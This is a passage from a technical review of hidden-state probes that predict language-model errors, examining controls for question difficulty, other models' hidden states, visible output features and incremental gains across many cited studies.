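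As reasoning effort rose, the probe's correlation with success rates fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The word-based classifier declined by about as much, and the probe's lead over it stayed between 0.15 and 0.19. The paper concludes that extended reasoning makes the model's success signal less accessible, but the similar declines suggest that the success rates themselves became less predictable. GPT-OSS solved 60% of the problems at low effort and 84% at high effort. With only five sampled answers per problem, many problems at high effort would have tied at or near a perfect score, and the order of the rest would have depended partly on luck.

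A second decline in the same paper is even less informative. The average AUROC for predicting GPT-OSS's majority answers on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as effort rose. About four fifths of that fall came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, where the AUROC fell from 0.731 to 0.375. At high effort the model got only two of the 30 wrong. On MATH, with 5,000 test problems, the AUROC hardly changed (0.848 at low effort and 0.855 at high).

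### Evidence that difficulty is not the explanation

*FACTCHECKMATE* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) tested whether question difficulty explained its results. The researchers trained classifiers to predict a model's errors from its hidden states over the question. For Llama-2-7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, the classifier was right 72.9% of the time. They reasoned that if it were only sorting questions into easy and hard, a classifier should also be able to do so from the word-embedding layer, which holds a fixed vector for each token before the model combines it with context. The same kind of classifier trained on that layer was right 52.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they concluded that question difficulty did not contribute to their result.

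This is good evidence that the classifier wasn't relying on particular words, such as the vocabulary of a medical specialty on which Llama performs poorly. But difficulty often depends on how the words combine. "Which drug treats this condition?" and "Which drug makes this condition worse?" share most of their words, yet one may be much harder than the other. The embedding layer can't capture that difference because it doesn't process the sentence as a whole. The classifier also reduced the token vectors to one by averaging them, taking maximums or keeping only the last token, which discards word order. The control therefore doesn't rule out that the classifier relied on question difficulty.

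It also covers only one model and one dataset, and MMLU would have been a more revealing choice. On MMLU, Alnuhait and colleagues predicted Llama-2-7B's errors from the question with 91.9% accuracy, and adding the answer's hidden states didn't help. They had turned the multiple-choice questions into open ones and counted an answer as right only if it matched the key exactly. A model will seldom match a long phrase exactly, and the question often makes clear whether the answer should be a long phrase or a single number. It's quite possible that much of the 91.9% comes from recognizing which kind of answer the question calls for.

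Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used a stricter comparison and found that the answer depends on the model and the questions. Each hidden-state probe had to outperform the best of several classifiers that used only the prompt's words, length and subject, any years it mentioned and, where available, a label for its expected difficulty. The first test set had 784 questions, including some about obscure facts and some about events after the model's training data ends. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 47% of the questions about earlier facts and 20% of those about later events. Nearly all the questions about later events name a year, so a probe can score well by detecting recent dates.

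On this set, a probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best prompt classifier. On obscure facts, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate than that classifier. Accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between parts of the data, so neither difference means much. Kazei also reports the best of 29 layers, which would probably produce a small positive margin even if the hidden states added nothing.

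For Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, hidden states beat the best prompt classifier by 21 to 25 points on samples from PopQA and TriviaQA with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Some of that lead may come from information in the question that simple classifiers miss, but it's hard to believe that all of it does. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the margin changed by less than 2 points between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. One possible cause is that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, a step the Qwen3 and Gemma reports don't describe. If so, tuning may have created or strengthened the signal in Llama rather than just preserved one from the base model.

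### Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question

Gekhman and colleagues' measure K removes the influence of difficulty and topic, because it only compares right and wrong answers to the same question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how this relates to the ordinary AUROC:

AUROC = λ · AUROC(same question) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(different questions)

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. Any score that depends only on the question gives both answers the same value, so its same-question AUROC is exactly 0.5.

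λ is usually tiny. The earlier example of 100 questions with ten answers each has 500 right and 500 wrong answers, which make 250,000 pairs. But each question, with nine answers of one kind and one of the other, contributes only nine pairs, or 900 in total. λ is 0.0036. Going from random to perfect ordering within questions would raise the overall AUROC by less than 0.002. With one answer per question, as in many probe experiments, λ is 0 and the overall AUROC can't contain any evidence about this ability.

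Bulut applied the decomposition to a reported finding that hidden states after only four tokens of reasoning predict whether a solution will succeed. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model generated the data, which consisted of 256 solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems. A reconstructed probe reached an AUROC of 0.849 over all problems, close to the original result. Its AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527) for solutions to the same problem, tested on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. Scoring each solution by the success rate of the model's other solutions to that problem, without reading the solution itself, gave an AUROC of 0.981 over all problems.

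A probe trained across problems may not have learned the weaker signal within them. To check, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training, which removes what its solutions have in common. The new probe was still at chance after four tokens and reached 0.556 after 32. In a separate check, probes fitted to individual problems found a strong signal in three of the 22. In two of those three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so the probe may have been detecting that the model was about to answer without reasoning.

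Reading so early may be part of the problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied output probabilities, not hidden states, in five reasoning models. It found that information about a question's difficulty is available early in a response, while information about whether that response is right is weaker and concentrated near the end.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* did find a signal within questions. It used synthetic logic questions and a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. On the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities, but that baseline included no measure of difficulty.

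On a second set of 1,164 questions, the baseline also included six facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline scored 0.681, the hidden states 0.683, and the two combined 0.734. The interval for the combination's improvement over the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the hidden states might add a little to question features, or nothing. But in 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), which difficulty can't explain because it is the same for both answers.

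However, the probe may have been detecting which answer stated its conclusion first. The wrong answer did so in 78% of all 237 pairs from the second set. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs and in only 52% of the others. A classifier based on the words of the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe (75% on the 73 pairs), so the signal was also visible in the text. The effect hasn't been confirmed elsewhere. The probe chose the right answer in 53% of pairs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 57% on a closely related model, and both intervals include chance.

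The same-question test removes too much information to settle the retained-calibration claim. Whether the model has stored the fact a question asks for is information about the model, but the test removes it because it's the same for every answer to that question. A probe that read the model's exact chance of success on each question would be perfectly calibrated, with probabilities specific to the model, yet its same-question AUROC would be 0.5. Any probe that reads the last token of the prompt also scores 0.5, because every sampled answer to a question starts from the same hidden state. A score above chance therefore shows that a probe detects more than the question, but a probe that scores at chance may still detect more than difficulty.

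A compromise is to compare different questions of similar difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) did this for confidence scores, though not for hidden-state probes. It measured a question's difficulty by how many of three other models had solved it, and compared right and wrong answers only when that number was the same. Across nine benchmarks and four models, the models' stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74. This method keeps information about what a particular model knows, which the same-question test removes. But three models give only four levels of difficulty, and questions on the same level can still differ greatly in difficulty, so part of the 0.74 may reflect those differences.

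## Checking whether another model's hidden states predict as well

A full-sized language model is a stricter control than the small sentence encoder that Seo and colleagues used, because it extracts much more information from a question. Researchers give a second model the same questions that the target model answered. They then train two probes to predict whether the target answered each question correctly. The own-state probe uses the target's hidden states, and the external probe uses the second model's.

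The second model can represent a question's topic, format and difficulty, but it has no access to whether the target has stored a particular fact. If the external probe does as well as the own-state probe, the own-state score isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because a probe can reach the same score without the target's hidden states. The target may still have self-knowledge, since the two probes may be using different information. A higher own-state score isn't conclusive either, because the target may represent questions better than the second model does, in which case its hidden states would predict any model's errors better.

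### Two models predicting each other's errors

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an early version of this test on two 12-billion-parameter base models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. They fine-tuned each model to predict from a TriviaQA question alone whether it would answer correctly. A's predicted probability averaged 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. B's averaged 0.409 and 0.477 on the same two sets. Each model therefore gave probabilities about 6 points higher to the questions that only it got right than to those that only the other did. But each model learned from labels of its own correctness, and those labels could have taught it which subjects it was bad at.

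They therefore also trained both models on the same correctness labels. For predicting A's correctness, starting from either model gave an AUROC of 0.863. For predicting B's, starting from B gave 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846.

Averaging the two directions makes such results easier to interpret, because a model that is simply the better reader gains as much in one direction as it loses in the other. If A(X→Y) is the AUROC when X predicts Y's correctness,

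own-model advantage = ½ · [A(X→X) − A(Y→X) + A(Y→Y) − A(X→Y)]

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the same kind of test on newer, instruction-tuned models. They fine-tuned each predictor on about 10,000 MMLU questions to predict whether a named model would answer correctly, and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as its confidence. The table gives AUROCs for predictions from the question alone and the own-model advantage calculated from them.

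| X and Y | X→X | Y→X | Y→Y | X→Y | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (Kadavath and colleagues) | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.703 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.714 | 0.005 |

The advantage is positive but tiny for all four pairs. When predicting its own correctness, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.730 in one comparison and 0.719 in another, so differences of about 0.01 could be variation between training runs. Xiao, Patil and colleagues conclude that models have little special access to their own correctness. That seems right for these experiments, although a small advantage remains possible.

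Studies also disagree about whether models have special access to their own behaviour, as opposed to their correctness. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same information. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's, and found no such advantage.

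### When the outside model also reads the answer

Showing the predictor the target's answer changes the test, because an outside model can then check the answer against its own knowledge. A model judging its own wrong answer often lacks the fact that would have prevented the error. With answers included, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama reached 0.788 on its own answers. Qwen also scores higher on MMLU (83.5% against 78.3%), and Xiao, Patil and colleagues attribute its better predictions to its greater knowledge.

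They also trained a single predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models. Its AUROC for Llama3.1-8B was 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a predictor trained on Llama's answers alone, though the general predictor had eight times as many examples, which may explain the difference. On Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in the training data, the general predictor reached an AUROC of 0.876 and an ECE of 0.017, while Phi-3-mini's own yes-or-no judgement scored 0.643 and 0.042. This result matters most for the retained-calibration claim. The predictor read only questions and written answers, not Phi-3-mini's hidden states, so it's possible to get very well-calibrated probabilities for a model's answers without using any uncertainty stored inside that model.

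The general predictor's calibration carried over less well to new questions than to new models. After training on MMLU, it ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA predictor. Refitting the scale of its probabilities on 5% of the TriviaQA data lowered its ECE to 0.031.

These predictors are fine-tuned language models, but probes on an outside model's hidden states also work well when that model is given the answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes on five models to flag invented names, dates and citations. The probes included small trainable additions to the model's layers. When a probe was applied to text written by a different model, its AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on text from its own model. The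 paper concludes that the probes mostly detect features of factuality that aren't specific to one model. Probes on larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the text, which fits the idea that the probes partly relied on the larger model's knowledge to check facts.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used outside models to detect responses that went beyond the passages supplied with the prompt. A linear probe on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached an AUROC of 0.879 on responses from six other models, including GPT-4. This is useful for monitoring closed models, but it is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because the passages and the response already contain what a reader needs to spot the problem. The experiment also didn't include a probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the response. *External Observers May See More Clearly*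 (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) made that comparison for finding the token where a false passage begins. The outside model matched or beat the model that wrote the text, even when the outside model was smaller. The test sets contained only between 57 and 707 such tokens, so the exact margins don't mean much.

### Questions on which the models disagree

The fairest test for private information therefore leaves the answer out, so the outside model can't check it. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) did this with linear probes on the last token of the question. The target models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each target, the study compared a probe on the model's own hidden states with probes on the other two models and on an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, which turns text into vectors but doesn't answer questions. Three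 datasets tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems).

The table gives the own-state probe's AUROC minus that of the best external probe, averaged over layers. "Disagreements" are questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

| Target | Questions | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
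|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | all | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Gemma | disagreements | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| Llama | all | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| Llama | disagreements | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 | +0.012 |
| Qwen | all | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.011 |
| Qwen | disagreements | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 | −0.060 |

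When all questions were included, only Gemma's correctness was clearly easier to predict from its own hidden states than from another model's, and only on factual questions. Gemma's hidden states were also often the best predictors of the other models' correctness, so they probably just encoded the questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a private signal. Depending on the dataset, two models were both right or both wrong on 72% to 83% of questions. Take 1,000 invented questions on which models A and B agree 80% of the time:

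| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 500 | 100 |
| A wrong | 100 | 300 |

Suppose B's hidden states reveal exactly whether B will succeed and nothing else. A probe that uses them to predict A's correctness ranks 500 × 300 = 150,000 of the 240,000 right–wrong pairs correctly and ties on 80,000, so it reaches an AUROC of 0.79 without any information about A's memory. If A's own states hold a weaker private signal, this external probe could match or beat the own-state probe even though that signal is real.

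On the 200 disagreements, B's success can't stand in for A's, because A is right exactly when B is wrong. When Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes on such questions only, the own-state probe predicted better in all nine factual settings, by 0.015 to 0.034, and every difference was statistically significant. Small neural networks gave the same pattern as linear probes. In mathematics, the own-state probe had no consistent advantage. One explanation is that success in mathematics depends mostly on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can represent, while success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorised.

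The probes were trained on all questions and tested only on the disagreements. Training them on disagreements would have given the external probe a shortcut. In the example, it could learn to detect whether B will succeed and predict the opposite for A, which would give a perfect score.

But training on all questions creates the reverse problem. The external probe learns to treat B's success as a sign that A will succeed too, which is always wrong on the disagreements. The score of the probe in the example would fall from 0.79 to 0. The own-state probe can therefore score higher partly because this pattern lowers the external probe's score. This would still show that hidden states contain private information, since the external probe must be using information specific to B, but the gap would overstate how much the target's own states contribute. Including the embedding model helps because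 it doesn't answer the questions, so a probe can't rely on whether its answers are correct.

### How large the private signal is

Ashuach and colleagues also express each gain as a share of the available room (the distance from the external probe's AUROC to 1). The nine factual gains on disagreements are between 3% and 7% of that room. The approximate AUROC of each probe can be calculated from the gain and its share. The own-state probes scored roughly 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements, compared with about 0.75 to 0.80 on all questions. For Gemma on HotpotQA and Llama on TriviaQA, the own-state probe scored about 0.50 and the best external probe slightly less. In those two settings, the gap may come mostly from the external probe performing worse than chance.

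Still, the pattern across layers suggests that the private signal is real. On factual questions the gap was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the model, and then grew. This is expected if the model retrieves a stored fact as it processes the question. Averaging over layers therefore understates the gap. When the researchers compared each probe's best layer and added the larger Qwen3-32B as another external source, the factual gains for the three original models ranged from 0.030 to 0.081. Qwen3-32B itself showed a gain on HotpotQA but essentially none on Mintaka.

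Ashuach and colleagues consider another explanation, that disagreements are just harder questions on which hidden states behave differently. They argue that this should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the external probes lost more. Their argument is a reasonable answer to the difficulty explanation, but it doesn't address the misleading signal, which affects only external probes.

Tuned models seem to hold some information that other models can't supply about whether they can recall a fact. But this information accounts for little of the AUROC that probe papers usually report. Across all questions, replacing the target's hidden states with another model's never lowered AUROC by more than 0.021. That figure may understate the private signal because it includes questions on which the models agree, while the figure for questions on which they disagree may overstate it, so a careful evaluation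 would report both.

The remaining signal is also the wrong kind of evidence for the retained-calibration claim, because Ashuach and colleagues measured how well probes rank questions, not whether their probabilities are calibrated. An own-state AUROC of 0.50 to 0.57 on disagreements supports few confident predictions there, and without the corresponding base models the experiment can't show whether tuning preserved the signal.

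### Surface cues in labels taken from hidden states

Even a label computed directly from a model's hidden states can be predictable from the input alone. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines experiments in which researchers gave a model example sentences labelled according to its own hidden states, then had it label new ones. They took success as evidence of introspection.

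In one of these experiments, the label recorded whether a sentence's hidden state lay high or low along the direction in which the states varied most. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe on only the average of the sentence's word embeddings, and it predicted the label at least as accurately as Llama-3.1-8B did. In another experiment, the label recorded how strongly a model favoured a stored fact over a false claim in the prompt. A probe given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted one version of this three-way label for Gemma 3 27B with 57% accuracy, compared with 48% for the model itself. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probe used something as simple as how common the names are.

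Singh and colleagues also tried removing the surface cues. In a version of the first experiment, the labels came from a probe that separated ethical from unethical actions. They shuffled that probe's training labels, so that it defined an arbitrary direction in the hidden states, unrelated to what the sentences meant. The model's accuracy at predicting the new labels dropped almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common one. This shows that the original results don't require privileged access (information about the model's internal state that the input doesn't provide), but it doesn't show that models lack such access.

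These experiments tested what models can report, but correctness probes can use the same cues. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, gave the target model a sentence listing them, and trained new probes on the resulting hidden states. The new probes kept 54% of the original probes' above-chance AUROC on Mintaka and about 75% on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH, but fell to chance on GSM1K.

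Much of a correctness probe's score on factual questions may come from how familiar the names are to the model. Familiarity depends partly on how famous a person or place is and partly on the text each model was trained on. Comparing two models can separate these effects only where their training data differ. If both models learned the same obscure names from the same web pages, a probe on the second model's hidden states can predict the target model's correctness by detecting what the second model has memorised. A tie between the two probes is then little evidence about whether the target's hidden states carry information about its own memory.

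## Measuring what hidden states add to the visible output

A probe may read something specific to the model without learning anything that the output doesn't already show. Besides surface features such as length, it can recover the token probabilities, which the model computes from the last layer's hidden states. Recovering these isn't enough to support the retained-calibration claim, which is that the hidden states contain uncertainty that the output has lost.

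Visible features often predict errors well. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that response length alone often matched or beat more complex methods of detecting false output. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays. A classifier that used only response length reached an AUROC of 0.843, and adding three other features, including confidence, raised it only to 0.858. Token probabilities are often informative too, but *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that the strength and direction of their correlation with correctness depend on the dataset.

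On some benchmarks, wording alone can be enough to separate correct answers from false ones. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that four of six benchmarks put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of them, a word-similarity score with no access to the model reached an AUROC of 0.98. On HaluBench, where the models wrote their own answers, this score was at chance and the two best hidden-state probes reached about 0.91. On another benchmark of freely written answers, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The HaluBench result is decent evidence for probes, but word similarity is a weak baseline because it ignores length and token probabilities.

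### The incremental gain

A more direct test is to build the best possible predictor from visible information, add the hidden states, and measure the improvement:

incremental gain = AUROC(visible + hidden) − AUROC(visible)

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed this kind of comparison for linguistic properties in *Conditional probing*, and they explain why comparing two separate scores can mislead. If hidden states encoded a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open, as with "run", a probe on them would do worse than a table listing each word's usual part of speech. Most words aren't ambiguous, so the table would score higher even though the hidden states would supply information it lacks. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar result for a Qwen model. A hidden-state probe and the entropy of the first output token (how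 widely the model spread its probability) had nearly identical AUROCs of 0.877 and 0.879, but combining them raised the AUROC by 0.07 over entropy alone.

The gain also depends on how much the baseline can extract from the text. The model computes its hidden states from the text, so they would add nothing to a baseline that already extracted all the text's information about correctness. Hewitt and colleagues therefore measure usable information, meaning what a particular kind of classifier can extract. A positive gain shows that the hidden states make some information about correctness easier to extract. If the baseline only counts words, some of the gain may arise because the hidden states represent the question better than word counts do. The small sentence encoder had the same weakness when used as a control.

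AUROC measures only ranking, so recalibrating a single output probability can't raise it, and a gain in AUROC from adding hidden states isn't evidence that they are calibrated.

### Two cybersecurity tasks with different ceilings

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured how much hidden states add to an unusually full baseline, using two tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the first task, which was recall, the models read the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to produce its catalogue identifier. A response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. A real identifier for the wrong technique counted as right, so the task tests for fabrication more than accuracy. The second task used about 1,750 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

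The baseline had five blocks of visible information:

- the answer itself, as an identifier or a letter
- surface features, such as length and format
- the text of the response or of the chosen option
- token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples, plus stated confidence in the recall task
- the prompt

Li and colleagues combined the blocks by two-level stacking. At the first level, a separate logistic regression predicted errors from each block. At the second, another logistic regression learned how much weight to give each of the five scores. It was trained on scores for answers that the first-level classifiers hadn't trained on, since otherwise it would give the most weight to whichever block had overfitted most. They then repeated the second step, adding only a sixth score from a linear probe on the hidden states.

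| Model and task | Visible | Hidden alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) | Share of available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) | 14% |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) | 24% |

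The probes look much better on recall than on multiple choice when judged alone, but on recall they add far less to the visible output. For Qwen, the identifier's text alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826. This is expected, since anyone with the catalogue could label every response perfectly by looking up the identifiers. The full visible baseline reached 0.9889, so the hidden states could add at most 0.0111.

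The last column of the table gives each gain as a share of the room available for improvement. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) recommends a similar correction, with a ceiling set by what the full input can predict. Qwen's raw gain was 18 times as large on multiple choice as on recall, but the two gains are almost the same share of the available room. The tiny raw gain on recall therefore doesn't show that the hidden states are less useful there. That gain is also too uncertain to support much of a conclusion, since its interval covers roughly 5% to 25% of the room.

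Part of the recall baseline's strength probably came from memorising identifiers, because the same ones could appear in training and test data. When Li and colleagues used different identifiers for training and testing, Qwen's baseline fell to 0.8094 and the gain from adding hidden states rose to 0.0285. This gain is 15% of the possible improvement over the baseline, close to the share in the main test, although they also had to redefine the labels and hidden states for the new split. In another variation, they rewrote each identifier as a statement that it exists and probed the hidden states for that statement. The probe's own AUROC rose from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but its gain over the baseline only reached 0.0043.

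The abstract reports gains of about 0.004 and 0.039. The 0.039 comes from a second analysis of Llama's multiple-choice answers, not from the main results table. In this analysis, the baseline used the model's full response as well as the option it chose. Llama usually explained its choice, and including the explanation raised the baseline's score from 0.7465 to 0.7689. The gain from hidden states fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 (interval 0.0264 to 0.0515), so about a third of what they had seemed to add was available in text that the first baseline left out. Qwen mostly answered with a single letter, and its gain barely changed.

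Leaving information out of the baseline makes the gain from hidden states look larger. Without token probabilities and sample agreement, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline dropped to 0.5684 and the gain rose to 0.2567, nearly nine times the main result, even though the combined predictor fell from 0.8487 to 0.8251. A study that compared hidden states only with the text would have reported a very large contribution from them.

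On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the block of token probabilities and sample agreement reached 0.8256 on its own, slightly above all five visible blocks combined. Hidden states improve on that block by 0.023, compared with 0.029 over the full baseline. A better probe might find more. Like Ashuach and colleagues' experiment, this one did not test base models or measure calibration.

### Whether a solution fails, and where

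Long reasoning traces give a visible baseline more information. Subhnil and colleagues' classifier on features of the written trace nearly matched their hidden-state probe. Adding the probe's score to those features still raised AUROC by 0.037 for Qwen3-4B and 0.041 for Qwen3-8B, and both intervals exclude zero. However, the baseline did not include token probabilities, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that including them could reduce the gain considerably.

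A gain can also be real but reflect something other than correctness. On GSM8K, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that adding hidden states from near the end of the response to length and token confidence raised AUROC from 0.731 to 0.797. A later check on other GSM8K problems showed that many answers marked wrong were unfinished. At the original limit of 224 tokens, 61% of answers counted as correct, compared with 94% of gradable answers at twice that limit. The hidden states may have partly predicted which solutions would reach the token limit.

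Subhnil and colleagues also tested whether their probes could find the step at which a failed solution became unrecoverable. They split each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and defined the target as the first step from which the success rate after restarting stayed at or below 10% for the rest of the trace. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within two steps of the target. Because the task used only failed solutions, it did not test whether the probes could predict that an answer was wrong.

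The baseline was a rule that used only the number of steps, L:

predicted step = round(f · (L − 1))

Here f is a single number fitted on other problems. With f = 0.75, for example, the rule would pick step 15 of a 21-step trace. Such a rule can work because solutions tend to become unrecoverable late in the trace.

Subhnil and colleagues tested two probes on 818 failed solutions by Qwen3-4B. One was trained on the success rates after restarting and the other on final right-or-wrong labels. They ran each probe with two sets of inputs and five random seeds, and the length rule did better in all 20 runs. It found the step in 45% of the solutions, compared with 32% to 38% for the probes. The first probe had trained on about two thirds of these solutions, which should have helped it. On problems left out of its training, both probes still did worse than the length rule in every run.

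A third probe, trained directly to predict the step, scored almost as well as the rule on a larger set of 2,289 failures (46.3% against 46.9%), though it too scored lower in all ten of its runs. In about a third of the failures, only the probe or only the rule found the step, about equally often. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar scores can hide different information in this way. Averaging five versions of the probe beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points with one training setup (interval 0.2 to 5.0), but with another setup the interval included zero. The hidden states therefore seem to contain a little information about the step beyond length, but nobody has measured how much they would add to the rule. Noise in the target also limits any predictor, because Subhnil and colleagues estimated each success rate from only 4 to 16 attempts.

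### When a small average gain matters

Defenders of probes can reply that an average is the wrong thing to measure. If token probabilities already identify most errors, hidden states have little left to add overall, but they could still be valuable for the errors that the model makes with high confidence. The arithmetic supports this. Take 960 invented answers with only two levels of visible confidence:

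| Visible confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 10 |
| Low | 50 | 200 |

Confidence alone gives an AUROC of 0.943. Even if adding the hidden states ranks all ten confident errors below every confident right answer, AUROC rises by only 0.022, to 0.965, when it doesn't improve the ranking among low-confidence answers.

The hidden states could also produce the same gain of 0.022 without helping on confident errors, if they ranked the low-confidence answers with an AUROC of 0.85 and the high-confidence ones at random. An overall gain like the 0.029 for Qwen could come from either pattern, so the reply is a hypothesis that needs its own test.

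Researchers should calculate the gain from hidden states separately within bands of visible confidence. They should define the bands by the score of the full visible predictor, because an answer with a high token probability may still look doubtful from its length or from disagreement between samples. The bands should be fixed before anyone looks at the results. The combined predictor should be able to use hidden states differently in each band, for instance through separate weights. Li and colleagues' second-level regression gives the hidden-state score the same weight everywhere, which could hide a benefit confined to confident answers.

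Such a test needs a lot of data because confident errors are rare. With ten errors and 700 right answers, a useless predictor's AUROC would vary by about 0.18 on either side of 0.5 by chance. Ten times as many answers would reduce this to about 0.06. Li and colleagues planned to measure the gain at different levels of token probability on the recall task, but they could not get a valid estimate because of a numerical fault in the stored probabilities.

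*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) makes this kind of comparison after dividing outputs into quarters by length instead of confidence. Within each quarter, its detector, which reads a model's internal states, beat an external judge and had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980. Differences in length between the quarters can't explain those scores, but the comparison doesn't control for token probabilities.

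*Unsure but Certain* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. It tested several signals that take little compute, including token confidence, entropy and answer length, and none ranked answers with an AUROC above 0.59. A classifier on the full hidden state reached 0.720. This is some evidence that hidden states can help when visible confidence is nearly useless, although the comparison did not include a classifier given the answer's text.

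Sampling more answers may help as much as a probe, without requiring access to hidden states. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the early probe did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to withhold once agreement among several answers to the same question was available. Sampling takes more compute than running a probe, and it can't reveal an error that the model confidently repeats in every answer.

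## Testing cases where correctness parts from recall and self-judgement

Hidden states may contain information that is missing from the visible output, but that information need not be about correctness. When a model answers correctly, it has usually recalled the answer and judged it to be right, so a probe could detect either recall or self-judgement and still score well. Only cases where correctness does not coincide with recall or self-judgement can show which of them the probe detects.

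Take 1,000 invented answers, each of which the model has either endorsed (judged correct) or rejected (judged wrong).

| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 50 |
| Wrong | 50 | 300 |

A probe that detects only endorsement ranks 600 × 300 = 180,000 of the 227,500 right–wrong pairs correctly and ties on another 45,000. The resulting AUROC of 0.89 makes it look like a good correctness probe. But on the 100 answers where correctness and endorsement conflict, its AUROC is 0, because every wrong answer is endorsed and every right one is rejected. A probe that detected only correctness would have an AUROC of 1 on those answers.

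A probe can score low on conflict cases and still have information about correctness. Suppose a probe gives an answer one point for being right and two points for being endorsed. Wrong endorsed answers then get 2 and right rejected answers get 1, so AUROC on the conflict cases is 0. Yet the probe separates right from wrong perfectly among the endorsed answers and among the rejected ones, and its overall AUROC is 0.99. The conflict test shows which signal has more weight in the probe's score.

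### Errors that come from recall

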